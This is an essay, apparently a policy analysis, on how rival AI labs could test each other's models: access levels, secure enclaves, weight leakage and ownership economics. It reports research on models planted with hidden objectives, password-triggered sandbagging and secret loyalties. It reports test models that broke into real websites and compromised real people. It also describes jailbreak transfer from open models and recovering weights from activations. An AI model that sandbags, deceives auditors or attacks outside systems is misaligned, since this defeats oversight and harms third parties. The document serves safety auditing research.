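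Labs have had little official guidance on the activities in between. In December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Under those guidelines, the agencies presumed a research project lawful if at least three other independent efforts could substitute for it, a condition that Felstead doubts would help frontier labs. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Congress could settle part of the question by passing a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would let labs share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to extract data.

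Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that a Supreme Court precedent may stop courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Labs would therefore do better to defend a joint test as a way to build better products than as a public service. They can also describe the planned test to the Justice Department, including who will see what and what may leave the clean room, and request a business review letter stating how the department would respond. A favourable letter would not stop a customer or competitor from suing.

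## How much safety research survives restricted access?

Every access control withholds something from the tester. A tester can check whether a model will help a user write malware by sending requests and reading the answers, so that test doesn't require access to the weights. To find out why the model agrees to help, the tester may need its internal activations, its training data or permission to retrain it.

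### Which research needs which access?

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager studied what access outside researchers need. They counted which kinds of access published papers had relied on and interviewed researchers. They grouped access into five categories: sampling from a model, fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples), inspecting its internals, modifying those internals, and having background information such as the training data. Most tests of a model's abilities needed only sampling, though some fine-tuning beforehand was preferable. Research into how a model works often required both inspecting and modifying its internals. Some researchers had dropped projects because they couldn't get enough access to a suitable model.

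*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information about the model. AL2 adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. AL3 is full white-box access with comprehensive information. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL3 for models with a sudden jump in abilities. They also count time as part of access, since a tester with only a few days can't design new tests or repeat odd results. Outside evaluators Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

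*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) describes what the developer risks at each level of access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote it for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google and advice from 39 experts. Two of the seven security risks it covers matter most when the tester is a competitor. One is model theft, which means getting a working copy of the model by taking the weights or by distillation. The other is capability reconstruction, which means learning enough about how the developer built the model to make a similar one.

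| Research | Access it needs | Level | Risk of theft | Risk of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Prompts and answers | AL1 | Medium | Low |
| Reading the model's reasoning | The full reasoning text | AL2 | Medium | Low |
| Fine-tuning | Training the model on new examples | AL2 | Medium | Not rated |
| Activation analysis | Some or all internal activations | AL2 or AL3 | High | Medium |
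| Weight editing | Changing the weights directly | AL3 | Medium | Not rated |
| Study of training data | The data and records of its use | AL2 or AL3 | Not rated | High |

These ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. They are also coarse, because a single rating covers both final answers and full reasoning, even though full reasoning is much more useful for distillation.

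Across all seven risks, the framework rates permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, because an intruder could remove the safety training or plant a backdoor. Rival labs should probably worry more about read access, because a developer can let the tester modify a copy on the developer's own servers and delete it afterwards, but the tester keeps whatever it learned from activations or training data.

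To prevent theft, Hurel and colleagues recommend secure enclaves and work environments that block exports. To prevent reconstruction, they would limit each interface to the agreed task, review query patterns, and contractually forbid testers from logging data for distillation. Logins should expire automatically when the project ends. Meta used few of these controls in 2023, when it gave approved researchers its LLaMA model with no technical limits on copying. The full weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

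### The argument against black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) first notes that a tester can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter, so the tester can easily miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances. Finding an example proves that a fault exists, but no number of good answers proves that a fault is absent.

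Access to a model's internal activations might provide better evidence that a behavior is absent than black-box access does. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. With black-box access, the tester can collect thousands of even-handed answers and still not know whether the next one will be even-handed. With activations, the tester can train a classifier to identify which kind of user the model is talking to. If no classifier can do this, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't adapt to them. But a classifier could also fail because the tester built it badly, so this evidence isn't proof.

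White-box access also makes it easier to search for harmful behaviour. A tester with the weights can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output, and use them to find prompts that break the model's safety training. Testers can get some of this benefit without the developer's help. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running such a search on an open model and trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones.

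Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that safety training has only hidden, since a small number of harmful examples can undo that training. Training data and development records can help a tester trace a fault to its source. Casper and colleagues call access to these records "outside-the-box", because a tester could have every weight and still not know what data the model was trained on.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit because it provides evidence about how the actual system behaves, works the same way for every model, and carries less risk than deeper access. A minimum may not be enough, so this argument is compatible with the view that audits need deeper access. The two positions differ on how much deeper access adds, which researchers can measure by planting a fault in a model and asking investigators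 to find it.

### Do investigators do better with more access?

Anthropic ran an early test of this kind in 2025. It trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. The team that failed had only API access, while the other three had the weights and the training data. This supports Casper and colleagues only weakly, because one team's failure could be due to its lack of weights, its lack of data or its choice of methods.

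*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder task. A model sandbags when it hides its abilities during a test. One group prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second group of three or four people had to identify the two sandbaggers. After 160 person-hours, using both black-box methods and the models' activations, it classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

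Access to activations helped somewhat, because probes (classifiers that read activations) gave better evidence of sandbagging than the black-box methods did. But the first group had also given the models harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives, and these habits set off false alarms.

The final score understates how useful fine-tuning was. Training on a single correct answer from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Some honest models improved too, so the investigators still couldn't tell the honest models from the sandbagging ones. A tester that only wants to measure capability doesn't need to make that distinction, because it can train every model this way and measure the result. This extra access, the most useful in the experiment, doesn't require sharing weights, because the developer can run the training on its own servers, as OpenAI did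 for customers who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through its API.

In other experiments, black-box methods have beaten white-box ones. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. The secret was a particular word, a coded instruction or the user's gender, and a smaller model, the auditor, tried to guess it. White-box methods consistently helped the auditor, but a black-box method called prefilling did best for all three kinds of secret. In prefilling, a tester writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model completes the sentence.

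The largest comparison comes from Sheshadri and colleagues, who built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Type | Successful runs |
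|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue plain text, with a helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The last row gives the worst white-box result. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing.

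One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the white-box tools helped the investigator discover this. A black-box tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

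These results don't show that an ordinary API is enough, because the developer may have to specially enable prefilling, writing the user's messages and continuing plain text. These methods count as black-box because the tester sees only text. They did no better than ordinary chat unless a second AI model wrote varied prompts for them.

The investigator agent also used internal evidence badly. One model faked solutions to programming problems. A white-box tool found features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions and missed the fault. A stronger investigator might do better with the same evidence. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

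Black-box methods can also fail completely when a fault is narrow, as Casper and colleagues feared. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five fixed black-box techniques detected a model's hidden loyalty only when the auditors already knew whom it served.

*How to train your model organism* (2026), which tested audits on medical models with planted biases, helps explain why the results vary so much. All three white-box methods helped an auditing agent find racial bias, but altering the activations made age bias harder to find. Black-box audits did best on the models that most often mentioned the bias in their own writing. This is a good reason to give testers the full reasoning text, but they may also need access to the model's internals to find faults it never writes about.

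On this evidence, a lab could do much of its safety research on a rival's model through an API that offered chat, prefilling, fine-tuning and access to the model's full reasoning. Access to internals would also help find some faults, though less reliably than proponents of white-box audits suggest. The experiments used deliberately planted faults, mostly in models far smaller than the frontier labs' best, so the relative value of API access and access to internals may differ for faults that arise by accident.

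Outside testers often have only API access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), and access to internals, source code and training data is "currently highly limited". Even the API access may come with the safeguards meant for ordinary customers. In a comment on the 2026 forum post *Model access for third-parties*, one safety researcher complained that cybersecurity safeguards had become a huge problem for their group's experiments, including those on Claude Opus 4.8. A developer could relax these safeguards for an invited tester without exposing any weights.

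### Looking inside without taking the weights

Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the tester can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examines ways to carry out such tests securely. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, gives a three-part design for doing so.

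The model runs in a secure enclave. A standard interface inside the enclave supplies selected internal signals to the tester's code without revealing the weights. All of the code's output must pass through a controlled exit that limits how much information can leave.

To test a rival's model for deception, a lab could submit questions and a probe trained to recognise deception. The enclave would run the questions through the model, pass the activations from an agreed layer to the probe, and delete them once the probe had scored them. The exit would release only one score per answer.

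According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for use. The interface for internal signals exists only as a detailed design, which engineers still have to build and test.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels where Tlaie works, has tried part of a similar design with Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave services. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) is Tinfoil's account of the work. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave with eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs and read its activations with *vLLM-Lens*, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute. Pour Demain also demonstrated controls on who could request data and what could leave the enclave.

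With the tool attached, GLM-5.1 ran 33.4% slower inside the enclave than outside it, compared with 6.7% slower in normal use. Normally, the central processor records the hundreds of instructions a GPU needs to produce a token and replays them with a single command. The tool copies out activations as each layer runs, so the processor must send the instructions one at a time, and the enclave delays each one.

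That percentage excludes the larger delay caused by the tool itself. In timings for another model, a task took 0.445 seconds with neither the enclave nor the tool, 1.567 seconds with the tool alone and 2.168 seconds with both. Using both took nearly five times as long as normal use, and most of the added time came from the tool rather than encryption. At that rate, a three-day test would take about two weeks, although the labs could reserve the slow mode for questions that need activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a redesigned tool could confine the slow mode to the layers it reads.

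Pour Demain's test shows that a tester can study a very large model's activations inside an enclave. It doesn't show that the controls would stop a rival, because anyone can download the model, GLM-5.1, so nobody had a reason to attack the controls. Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot protected a proprietary model but gave the testers only its answers. Neither project combined secret weights with access to internals, which rival labs would need. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

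The enclave design could support research that changes a model as well as research that only inspects it. Pour Demain's proposal lets testers alter activations and calculate gradients inside the enclave. The design suits training data less well, because a researcher looking for an unexpected cause of a fault usually has to browse the data and will remember some of it.

### What does each extra signal give away?

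Each further signal helps the researcher and also gives a rival more to copy. Casper and colleagues warn that some signals would let a tester work out the weights themselves. Much of a model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*, to produce a new list, *y*:

*y* = *Wx*.

A tester that sees both *x* and *y* for enough tokens can solve for *W*. Suppose each list has 10,000 numbers. The tester collects 10,000 sufficiently different tokens and arranges their lists as the columns of two square tables, *X* and *Y*. Then

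*W* = *YX*⁻¹.

The tester has recovered 100 million weights, to within small rounding errors, from a text the length of a long magazine article. The tester can do the same for every other table whose inputs and outputs it can see.

The interface should therefore never release the numbers on both sides of the same table. *vLLM-Lens* avoids the simplest version of this attack because it reads only the residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer adds to. Several tables and more complicated steps lie between one reading and the next, so the tester can't solve for the weights directly. The tester could still train its own layers to produce the same numbers, which would provide more guidance than the text used in ordinary distillation.

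The weights are safest if the controlled exit releases only summaries. In a test with 50,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, one two-byte score per answer adds up to 100 KB, while the raw activations from a single layer take up 1 TB. A rival could still learn something about the model's design from a summary. Pour Demain's proposal includes an analysis of which specialised parts of the model handle each token. Even a short report of the results could reveal how many parts there are and how the developer uses them.

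Releasing only scores also makes research harder, because the tester has to know in advance what to measure. Sheshadri and colleagues found that raw output from white-box tools was too long and noisy for their investigator until they had filtered it several times. A tester could do most of this work on an open model and bring the finished tool to the enclave. But a tool tuned on one model may give misleading scores on another, and the obvious way to check a strange score is to look at the activations behind it, which the tester can't do when only scores are released.

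The labs could allow a limited number of such checks. One layer's activations for a single answer would take up 20 MB, so inspecting 100 suspicious answers would release 2 GB. That is 0.2% of the full terabyte and might be enough to tell a real warning from a false alarm, but it would also cover 100,000 tokens, ten times as many as the calculation above requires. The labs would therefore have to agree on which layers the tester may see as well as how much data, and apply both limits to the whole project so that the tester couldn't collect the other side of a table in a later request.

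## What does joint ownership do that access controls cannot?

With good access controls, a lab can do a lot of safety research on a rival's model and take away little that it could copy. This suggests a short argument for replacing joint ownership:

1. Labs would form a joint venture to stop each other from appropriating what they share.
2. Access controls stop appropriation.
3. So access controls can replace a joint venture.

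The conclusion that access controls can replace a joint venture follows only if preventing appropriation is the venture's whole purpose and the controls prevent all the appropriation that the venture would have prevented. Both claims are doubtful. Even Oxley and Sampson, whose main subject is leakage, note that firms also choose joint ventures to discourage free-riding, where one partner leaves the hard work to the other.

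### Rewarding effort that nobody can verify

Suppose the tester and the developer agree to spend a year looking for ways to detect deception in the developer's models. Their contract can require the tester to send four researchers, but it can't make the tester choose its most inventive people or make them think hard. The developer might notice that the tester was holding back, but would struggle to prove it to a judge. An enclave wouldn't help, because its log records when the researchers ran their code but can't measure how much thought they put into it.

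In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) base a theory of ownership on effort that no court can verify. In their model, the managers of two firms sign a contract, make such efforts, and then bargain over the proceeds. A manager who owns an asset can bargain harder, because an owner may use it in any way that the contract doesn't rule out. That manager expects to keep more of what the effort produces and so works harder, while a manager who has given up control does less.

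*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) gives the example of a chef on a yacht. At a cost of 100, the chef can learn a cuisine worth 240 to a tycoon, the only possible customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal three-way split would leave the chef 80, which doesn't cover the cost, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef can ignore the skipper, who is easy to replace, and expects half of the 240, so learning the cuisine is worthwhile.

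In this version of the theory, owning an asset means only being able to exclude others from it. A developer that runs its model behind an API already has that power, and access controls make its sole ownership more secure. A joint venture would instead give the tester part of the control. A tester that depends on a log-in has a weak claim to what its work produces.

A share in a venture's profits would also reward effort, but Hart and Moore point out that a firm can buy such a share by contract, as long as a court can verify the profits. Grossman and Hart assume that any audit an owner can carry out in a subsidiary is equally possible in a separate company, which weakens the usual claim that a joint venture improves monitoring. They allow, however, that an owner may be able to inspect things the contract does not mention.

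### Deciding what the contract left out

Grossman and Hart illustrate residual control rights with a publisher that has ordered a fixed number of copies from a printer. If another print run becomes profitable and the contract doesn't mention one, the owner of the press decides whether to print it. Two labs could easily face a similar gap in their contract. Suppose the tester builds a probe to detect deception, and it also turns out to make the developer's models cheaper to train. The developer owns the model, the tester owns the probe, and the contract covers only safety results. A joint venture that owned both would also own the discovery, and its board would decide whether to use, sell or publish it.

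A contract could do part of what joint ownership does by giving both labs equal rights to any unexpected result. But if one lab then wanted to publish the result and the other wanted to keep it secret, they would have to negotiate again.

Plans can also fail during the work. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* describes a 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's models with the testing company Irregular. The models had internet access by mistake and broke into a real website that shared its name with the simulation's fictional company. Anthropic had disclosed a very similar case a week earlier. An unnamed source told Axios that the test environments had internet access to make the results realistic. But the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so it was unclear how each expected the tests to run.

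Controls against copying would not have helped in this case, because nobody copied anything. An enclave that blocked outside connections might have contained the models, but only if the partners had agreed to block those connections. The manager of a joint venture could have settled that question with one instruction, if somebody had raised it.

However, an organisation with full authority over its own test can have similar problems. On the same day, the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 actions by models to compromise real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and not told them to stay off it. It then began building tighter network controls and a system to block malicious agents in real time, while OpenAI and Irregular started work on guidance for containing models during tests.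 None of these steps required joint ownership. Common authority helps partners decide faster once they have noticed a gap, but it doesn't help them notice it.

### Do partners in joint ventures learn more?

Labs sometimes want knowledge to pass between them, especially the tacit kind that people learn by working together. Mowery, Oxley and Silverman (1996), in *Strategic Alliances and Interfirm Knowledge Transfer*, tested whether joint ventures are better at this. Unlike the studies of managers' choices, theirs tried to measure what the partners learned. It used the earlier patents that each new patent cites. For firms A and B, the measure is

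cross-citation rate = citations of B's patents in A's patents ÷ all citations in A's patents.

If the rate rises after an alliance begins, A has probably started to build on B's technology. Mowery and colleagues added both partners' rates and compared patents from before and after the alliance. They studied 792 alliances formed in 1985 and 1986 with at least one American partner, including 132 equity joint ventures.

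On average, the partners' rates rose no more than those of 858 randomly matched pairs of firms. But individual partners' rates rose or fell by more than those of the matched pairs, because some partners became more alike while others specialised in different technologies. Among the 191 alliances whose partners became more alike, the rate rose significantly more in joint ventures than under contracts. One-way contracts, such as licences, led to less transfer than two-way ones. Frankort (2013) cites a later study by Oxley and Wada as evidence of greater transfer in joint ventures.

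The evidence for joint ventures is only suggestive. Equity had no significant effect in a smaller test, with 155 observations, that also controlled for firms' size and research spending. Firms that planned to teach each other a lot may have chosen joint ventures for that reason. Patents record only written knowledge, so Mowery and colleagues have to assume that tacit knowledge moves along with it.

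Citations also can't show whether a partner wanted to share what it knew. A firm that copied a partner's technique without permission and improved on it would cite the same patents as a firm whose partner taught it willingly. Joint ventures may therefore make teaching easier, leaks more likely, or both. In the alliances whose partners became more alike, firms in the same industry learned less from each other. For two AI labs, that would be a drawback if they wanted to share methods, but an advantage if they feared copying.

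*Know-how disclosure and incomplete contracts* (Rosenkranz and Schmitz, 1999) gives one reason why joint owners might teach each other more. Suppose the tester knows a technique that would add $10 million to the value of a joint project. Once the developer understands the technique, it could also earn $14 million more without the tester. When the two labs later divide the project's value, each gets what it could earn alone plus half of what remains.

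If the developer owns the model they are working on, explaining the technique changes the tester's payoff by

½ × (10 − 14) = −2,

so the tester says nothing. If the labs own the model jointly and each can veto its use, the developer can earn nothing alone. Explaining the technique then brings the tester ½ × 10 = 5.

This conflicts with the theory's standard result that no more than one party should have a veto over an asset. In a separate paper, Schmitz finds that a mutual veto cannot be the best arrangement once partners can hold ownership shares instead. Economic theory therefore gives only qualified support to the equal partnership that two rival labs would probably choose.

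The approval step in an enclave also gives each lab a veto, but it restrains the developer only if there is no copy of the asset outside the enclave. The developer normally keeps the original weights on its own servers, where it can apply anything the tester has taught it. A veto would work better for something the labs had created inside the enclave and neither had a copy of, such as a jointly trained deception detector.

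### What neither control nor ownership can hold

The argument's second premise is roughly right for weights and test questions, which the labs can keep inside a machine, but wrong for ideas that visiting researchers take home. The developer can't take back an idea as it could a borrowed machine. Subramanian (2008) notes in *Firm Boundaries in the New Economy* that the owner can only go to court, as Polaroid did when Kodak made its own instant camera.

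Ownership doesn't retain people very well either. After AOL bought Netscape, many of the browser company's engineers left and its market position suffered. Rajan and Zingales, in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, describe a dispute at the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. When investors tried to cut the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi, he left and took many key executives and some important clients with him. A joint venture between labs could lose its best researchers in the same way, though its shareholders would have less reason to encourage them to leave.

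Subramanian also tested when high-technology firms restrict access and when they change ownership. Where both partners could easily copy each other, they were less likely to include a licence, a research agreement or a technology transfer in their alliance. Where one partner could copy more easily than the other, they were more likely to form a joint venture with a majority owner. Two frontier labs are probably about equally good at copying, which is a reason for them to adjust access before considering ownership. But Subramanian inferred firms' ability to copy from their patents, and left out ventures in which the partners hold equal stakes.

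### Who controls the switch?

Access controls also let the lab that runs them threaten to withdraw access, a problem economists call hold-up. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. The contract between them can't list every possible impurity, so the mine's owner can later demand a high price for coal with less ash. If the power plant's owner also owned the mine, they could order cleaner coal, but the mine's manager would have less reason to think of improvements, because the owner could take some of the benefit.

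A tester whose tests work on other models faces little risk of hold-up, but one that builds tools for a single model's internals faces more. Suppose the tools cost $10 million and the research they make possible is worth $16 million to the tester, but only while it has access to the model. Once the tester has spent the money, the developer threatens to cut off access. If they split the $16 million equally, the tester receives $8 million and loses $2 million. A tester that expects this won't build the tools, even though the project would have produced a net gain of $6 million.

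A contract can make the developer's threat to cut off access expensive to carry out. If the developer had to pay the tester $3 million for doing so, the tester would start the bargaining $3 million ahead and the developer $3 million behind. An equal split of the gain from continuing would then leave the tester with $11 million, enough to pay for the tools. But developers sometimes have good reason to cut off a partner, such as suspected distillation. The contract would have to exempt those cases, and the labs could end up arguing about proof of misuse, a dispute that access controls were supposed to avoid.

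Joint ownership with a mutual veto would stop the developer from shutting the tester out and carrying on alone. Since either lab could stop the project, the tester could also threaten the developer. This might make both labs behave, or it might let either one cause a deadlock.

Rajan and Zingales argued in *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998) that access can sometimes motivate people better than ownership. Access to a critical resource gives people power only if they make the right investment in it, such as learning to use it well. An owner has power over an asset without making that investment, and ownership can also discourage people from specialising. A tester that became unusually good at finding faults in the developer's model would be hard to replace, so the developer would want to offer it good terms to stay. Controlled access could therefore reward the effort that nobody can verify.

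The reward depends on the developer needing the tester more than it worries about the tester. This is often true of a company and its own staff. But if the tester is a rival lab, the developer may be glad to see even a very skilled one go, particularly if the tester's knowledge of the model would help it compete. The developer would have a stronger reason not to abuse its control if the two labs expected to test each other's models every year, since it would then lose access to the other lab's model. Grossman and Hart think repeated dealings help partners in this way whether or not they have a common owner.

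### Short tests with public results

Much safety testing needs few of the functions of joint ownership described so far. Suppose the tester spends two weeks running tests it already has, the labs work separately, and they publish the results. The tester has built nothing that the developer could use as leverage against it, and the labs only have to anticipate two weeks of events in their contract. Nobody has to decide who may use the results, because they are public. Researchers named on a public report also have some reason to do good work.

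For such a test, the argument for replacement succeeds even though its first premise is false, because the labs don't need the things a joint venture does that access controls can't. But each condition matters, and two labs inventing a new way to supervise AI systems, the hard case described earlier, would probably meet none of them. They would need joint ownership for most of what it offers, unless software could provide the same things.

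### Selling an idea without revealing it first

Trade in ideas is one task that software might take over. In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that buyers won't pay for an idea without knowing what it is, but no longer need to pay once they know. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes to solve this problem with AI agents in a secure enclave.

The seller's agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent, which checks it and offers a price within a fixed budget. If both agents accept, the enclave releases the idea to the buyer and the money to the seller at the same time. If either refuses, the enclave deletes everything. The buyer's human staff don't see the idea until the buyer has paid.

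In the model, an idea is worth *ω* if the buyer invests in it, but only *α*₀*ω* if the seller has to develop it alone. Without an enclave, the seller reveals nothing and keeps *α*₀*ω*. With a secure one, the seller reveals everything and the agents split the gain equally, which gives a price of

*P* = ½(1 + *α*₀)*ω*.

If an idea is worth $60 million with a buyer and $24 million without one, *α*₀ is 0.4 and the price is $42 million. Each side is $18 million better off than if the idea had stayed secret.

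This result can still hold when agents misjudge the price, because the seller's agent rejects offers that are too low and the budget limits how much the buyer can overpay. In one example, where ideas are worth between 0 and 1, a buyer with a budget cap profits on average with errors of up to 0.6, compared with 0.4 without a cap.

Using cryptography to prove a single property of an idea, instead of showing the agent the whole idea, can disclose too little or too much. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who receives proof that a machine can lift 10,000 pounds on little petrol, pays for what sounds like a forklift, and receives an elephant. During the Second World War, just learning that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped a rival programme.

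The result depends heavily on the enclave's security. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret between enclaves from different providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. If *p* is the chance of detecting a breach and *C* is the penalty, their formula says that the arrangement protects ideas worth up to

*Φ* = *kC*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*] ÷ (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With three providers and a $20 million penalty, the limit is $420 million if the chance of detection is 50%, and about $22 million if it is 10%. Attacks on an enclave's memory may leave little trace, so the lower figure could be more realistic.

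The derivation is also inconsistent. The formula uses the chance that at least one of the *k* breaches is detected, but the step before it uses *p*^*k*, the chance that all of them are. Using *p*^*k*, a 50% chance of detection would protect ideas worth less than $9 million. Anyone using the model to set a limit for a real secret would have to determine which version applies.

Other assumptions suit an inventor and an investor better than two AI labs. The model ignores the seller's loss when the buyer uses the idea to compete with it, and that loss could exceed any price the buyer would pay. The agents also have to judge what an idea is worth, but assessing a new training method might require an expensive training run, and a researcher's judgement about borderline answers is hard to upload at all. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) has since used a language model as the seller's agent,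 with instructions that explain the enclave's guarantees. An agent in that role would also have to confirm that the enclave was genuine before revealing anything.

Even if every assumption holds, the enclave protects the idea only until the sale, after which the buyer has it for good. That protection is enough for a single trade, but two labs doing research together would have to share ideas every day, often before anyone knew what they were worth.

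### Could an AI model act as referee?

A related proposal uses an AI model in an enclave as a referee between parties that don't trust each other. Both labs agree on an open model and sign the same instructions. Each sends in its private records, and the enclave releases only the answer they agreed to share, which might be a single yes or no. Researchers have built a working prototype.

Such a referee could take over two functions of joint ownership. It could read the tester's notes and drafts and report whether the tester's researchers had made a serious effort. If the contract made the referee's verdict binding, the labs could pay for effort that no court can observe. The referee could also search the tester's later training code for the developer's methods, which would raise the chance of proving misuse. In the earlier example, where cheating was worth $100 million and damages were $300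 million, a chance of proof above one in three would deter the tester without any equity.

The referee can judge only the records it receives, so a cheating lab could keep the incriminating code somewhere else. A lab could also test text on its own copy of the open model until it found some that fooled the referee. Using a secret model would make this harder, but then the labs would have to trust whoever supplied it. They would also need a way to appeal, because the referee could fail an honest lab by misreading unusual code.

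A board is harder for a referee to replace, because the instructions the labs write in advance will have gaps, as any contract does. The labs could let the referee decide everything the instructions don't cover, but that would give a model authority over some of their most valuable work, and they would probably want people to be able to overrule it.

The developer and the tester could set up a committee by contract to make decisions about the developer's model. But if the committee voted to retrain the model and the developer objected, the developer could refuse because it would still have the weights, and the tester would have to sue. If a joint venture held the only copy of the weights, its managers could start the training run.

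## Have rivals in other industries used technology in place of ownership?

Trucking firms, drug companies and banks have used technology to deal with partners they could not fully trust. The best measurements of how monitoring changes ownership come from trucking, but the partners there are firms, their drivers and their customers, not rivals.

### How black boxes changed truck ownership

Drivers who own their trucks have good reason to look after them. A driver in a company truck may prefer to speed and then take a long break, which wears out the truck. In the mid-1980s, the company had little way of finding out. But a driver who owns the truck can refuse the return load the company has arranged, so the company has to bargain over it.

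On-board computers gave companies another way to protect their trucks. The simpler kind, a trip recorder, cost about $500 and logged speed, acceleration and fuel use for the company to read when the truck came back. A real-time tracking system cost $3,000 to $4,000. It also reported the truck's location and let dispatchers, who match trucks to loads, send messages to the driver.

Baker and Hubbard (2004), in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, tested whether these devices reduced driver ownership. They used US Census surveys of 19,308 tractor-trailers in 1987, when hardly any had a device, and 35,204 in 1992. They grouped the trucks by home state, cargo, trailer type and distance, and compared how each group changed over the five years, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between the groups. The main estimates come from 426 groups with both driver-owned and company-owned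 trucks in both years.

Drivers owned 14.6% of the trucks in 1987 and 10.1% in 1992, and the share fell most where companies had installed the most on-board computers. A rise in adoption from zero to 20% was associated with an 8% fall in driver ownership overall and a 15% fall on long hauls, where drivers have the most opportunity to speed and then rest. Baker and Hubbard link between a quarter and a half of the decline to the computers. Fuel use is consistent with this. On long hauls, trip recorders were associated with an extra 0.29 miles per gallon for company drivers but only 0.13 for owners, who already had reason to drive carefully.

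Short hauls showed the opposite pattern, which Baker and Hubbard attribute to a bias from grouping the trucks. A simpler model covering all 3,676 groups found almost no effect, perhaps because nearly half of them had no driver-owned trucks to begin with, so the number could not fall.

Still, this is evidence that technology can substitute for ownership. A driver who owns the truck, like a tester with a share in a joint venture, has a reason to take care when nobody is watching. Once the company could monitor drivers with trip recorders, it had less need to let them own their trucks. A developer that could see what a tester did with its model would likewise have less reason to offer the tester a share. However, the developer could not monitor a tester as completely as a trip recorder monitors driving, because no device can log what a researcher remembers.

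### Why two devices had opposite effects

An earlier study, *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* (Baker and Hubbard, 2003), looked instead at whether shippers (companies with goods to move) use their own trucks or hire a trucking firm. It added the 1997 survey and compared groups of trucks by which device had spread fastest among them. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of trucks that belonged to shippers' own fleets.

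| Groups of trucks | 1987 to 1992 | 1992 to 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Few new devices | 0 | −2 |
| Mostly new trip recorders | +4 | +4 |
| Mostly new real-time systems | −1 | −3 |

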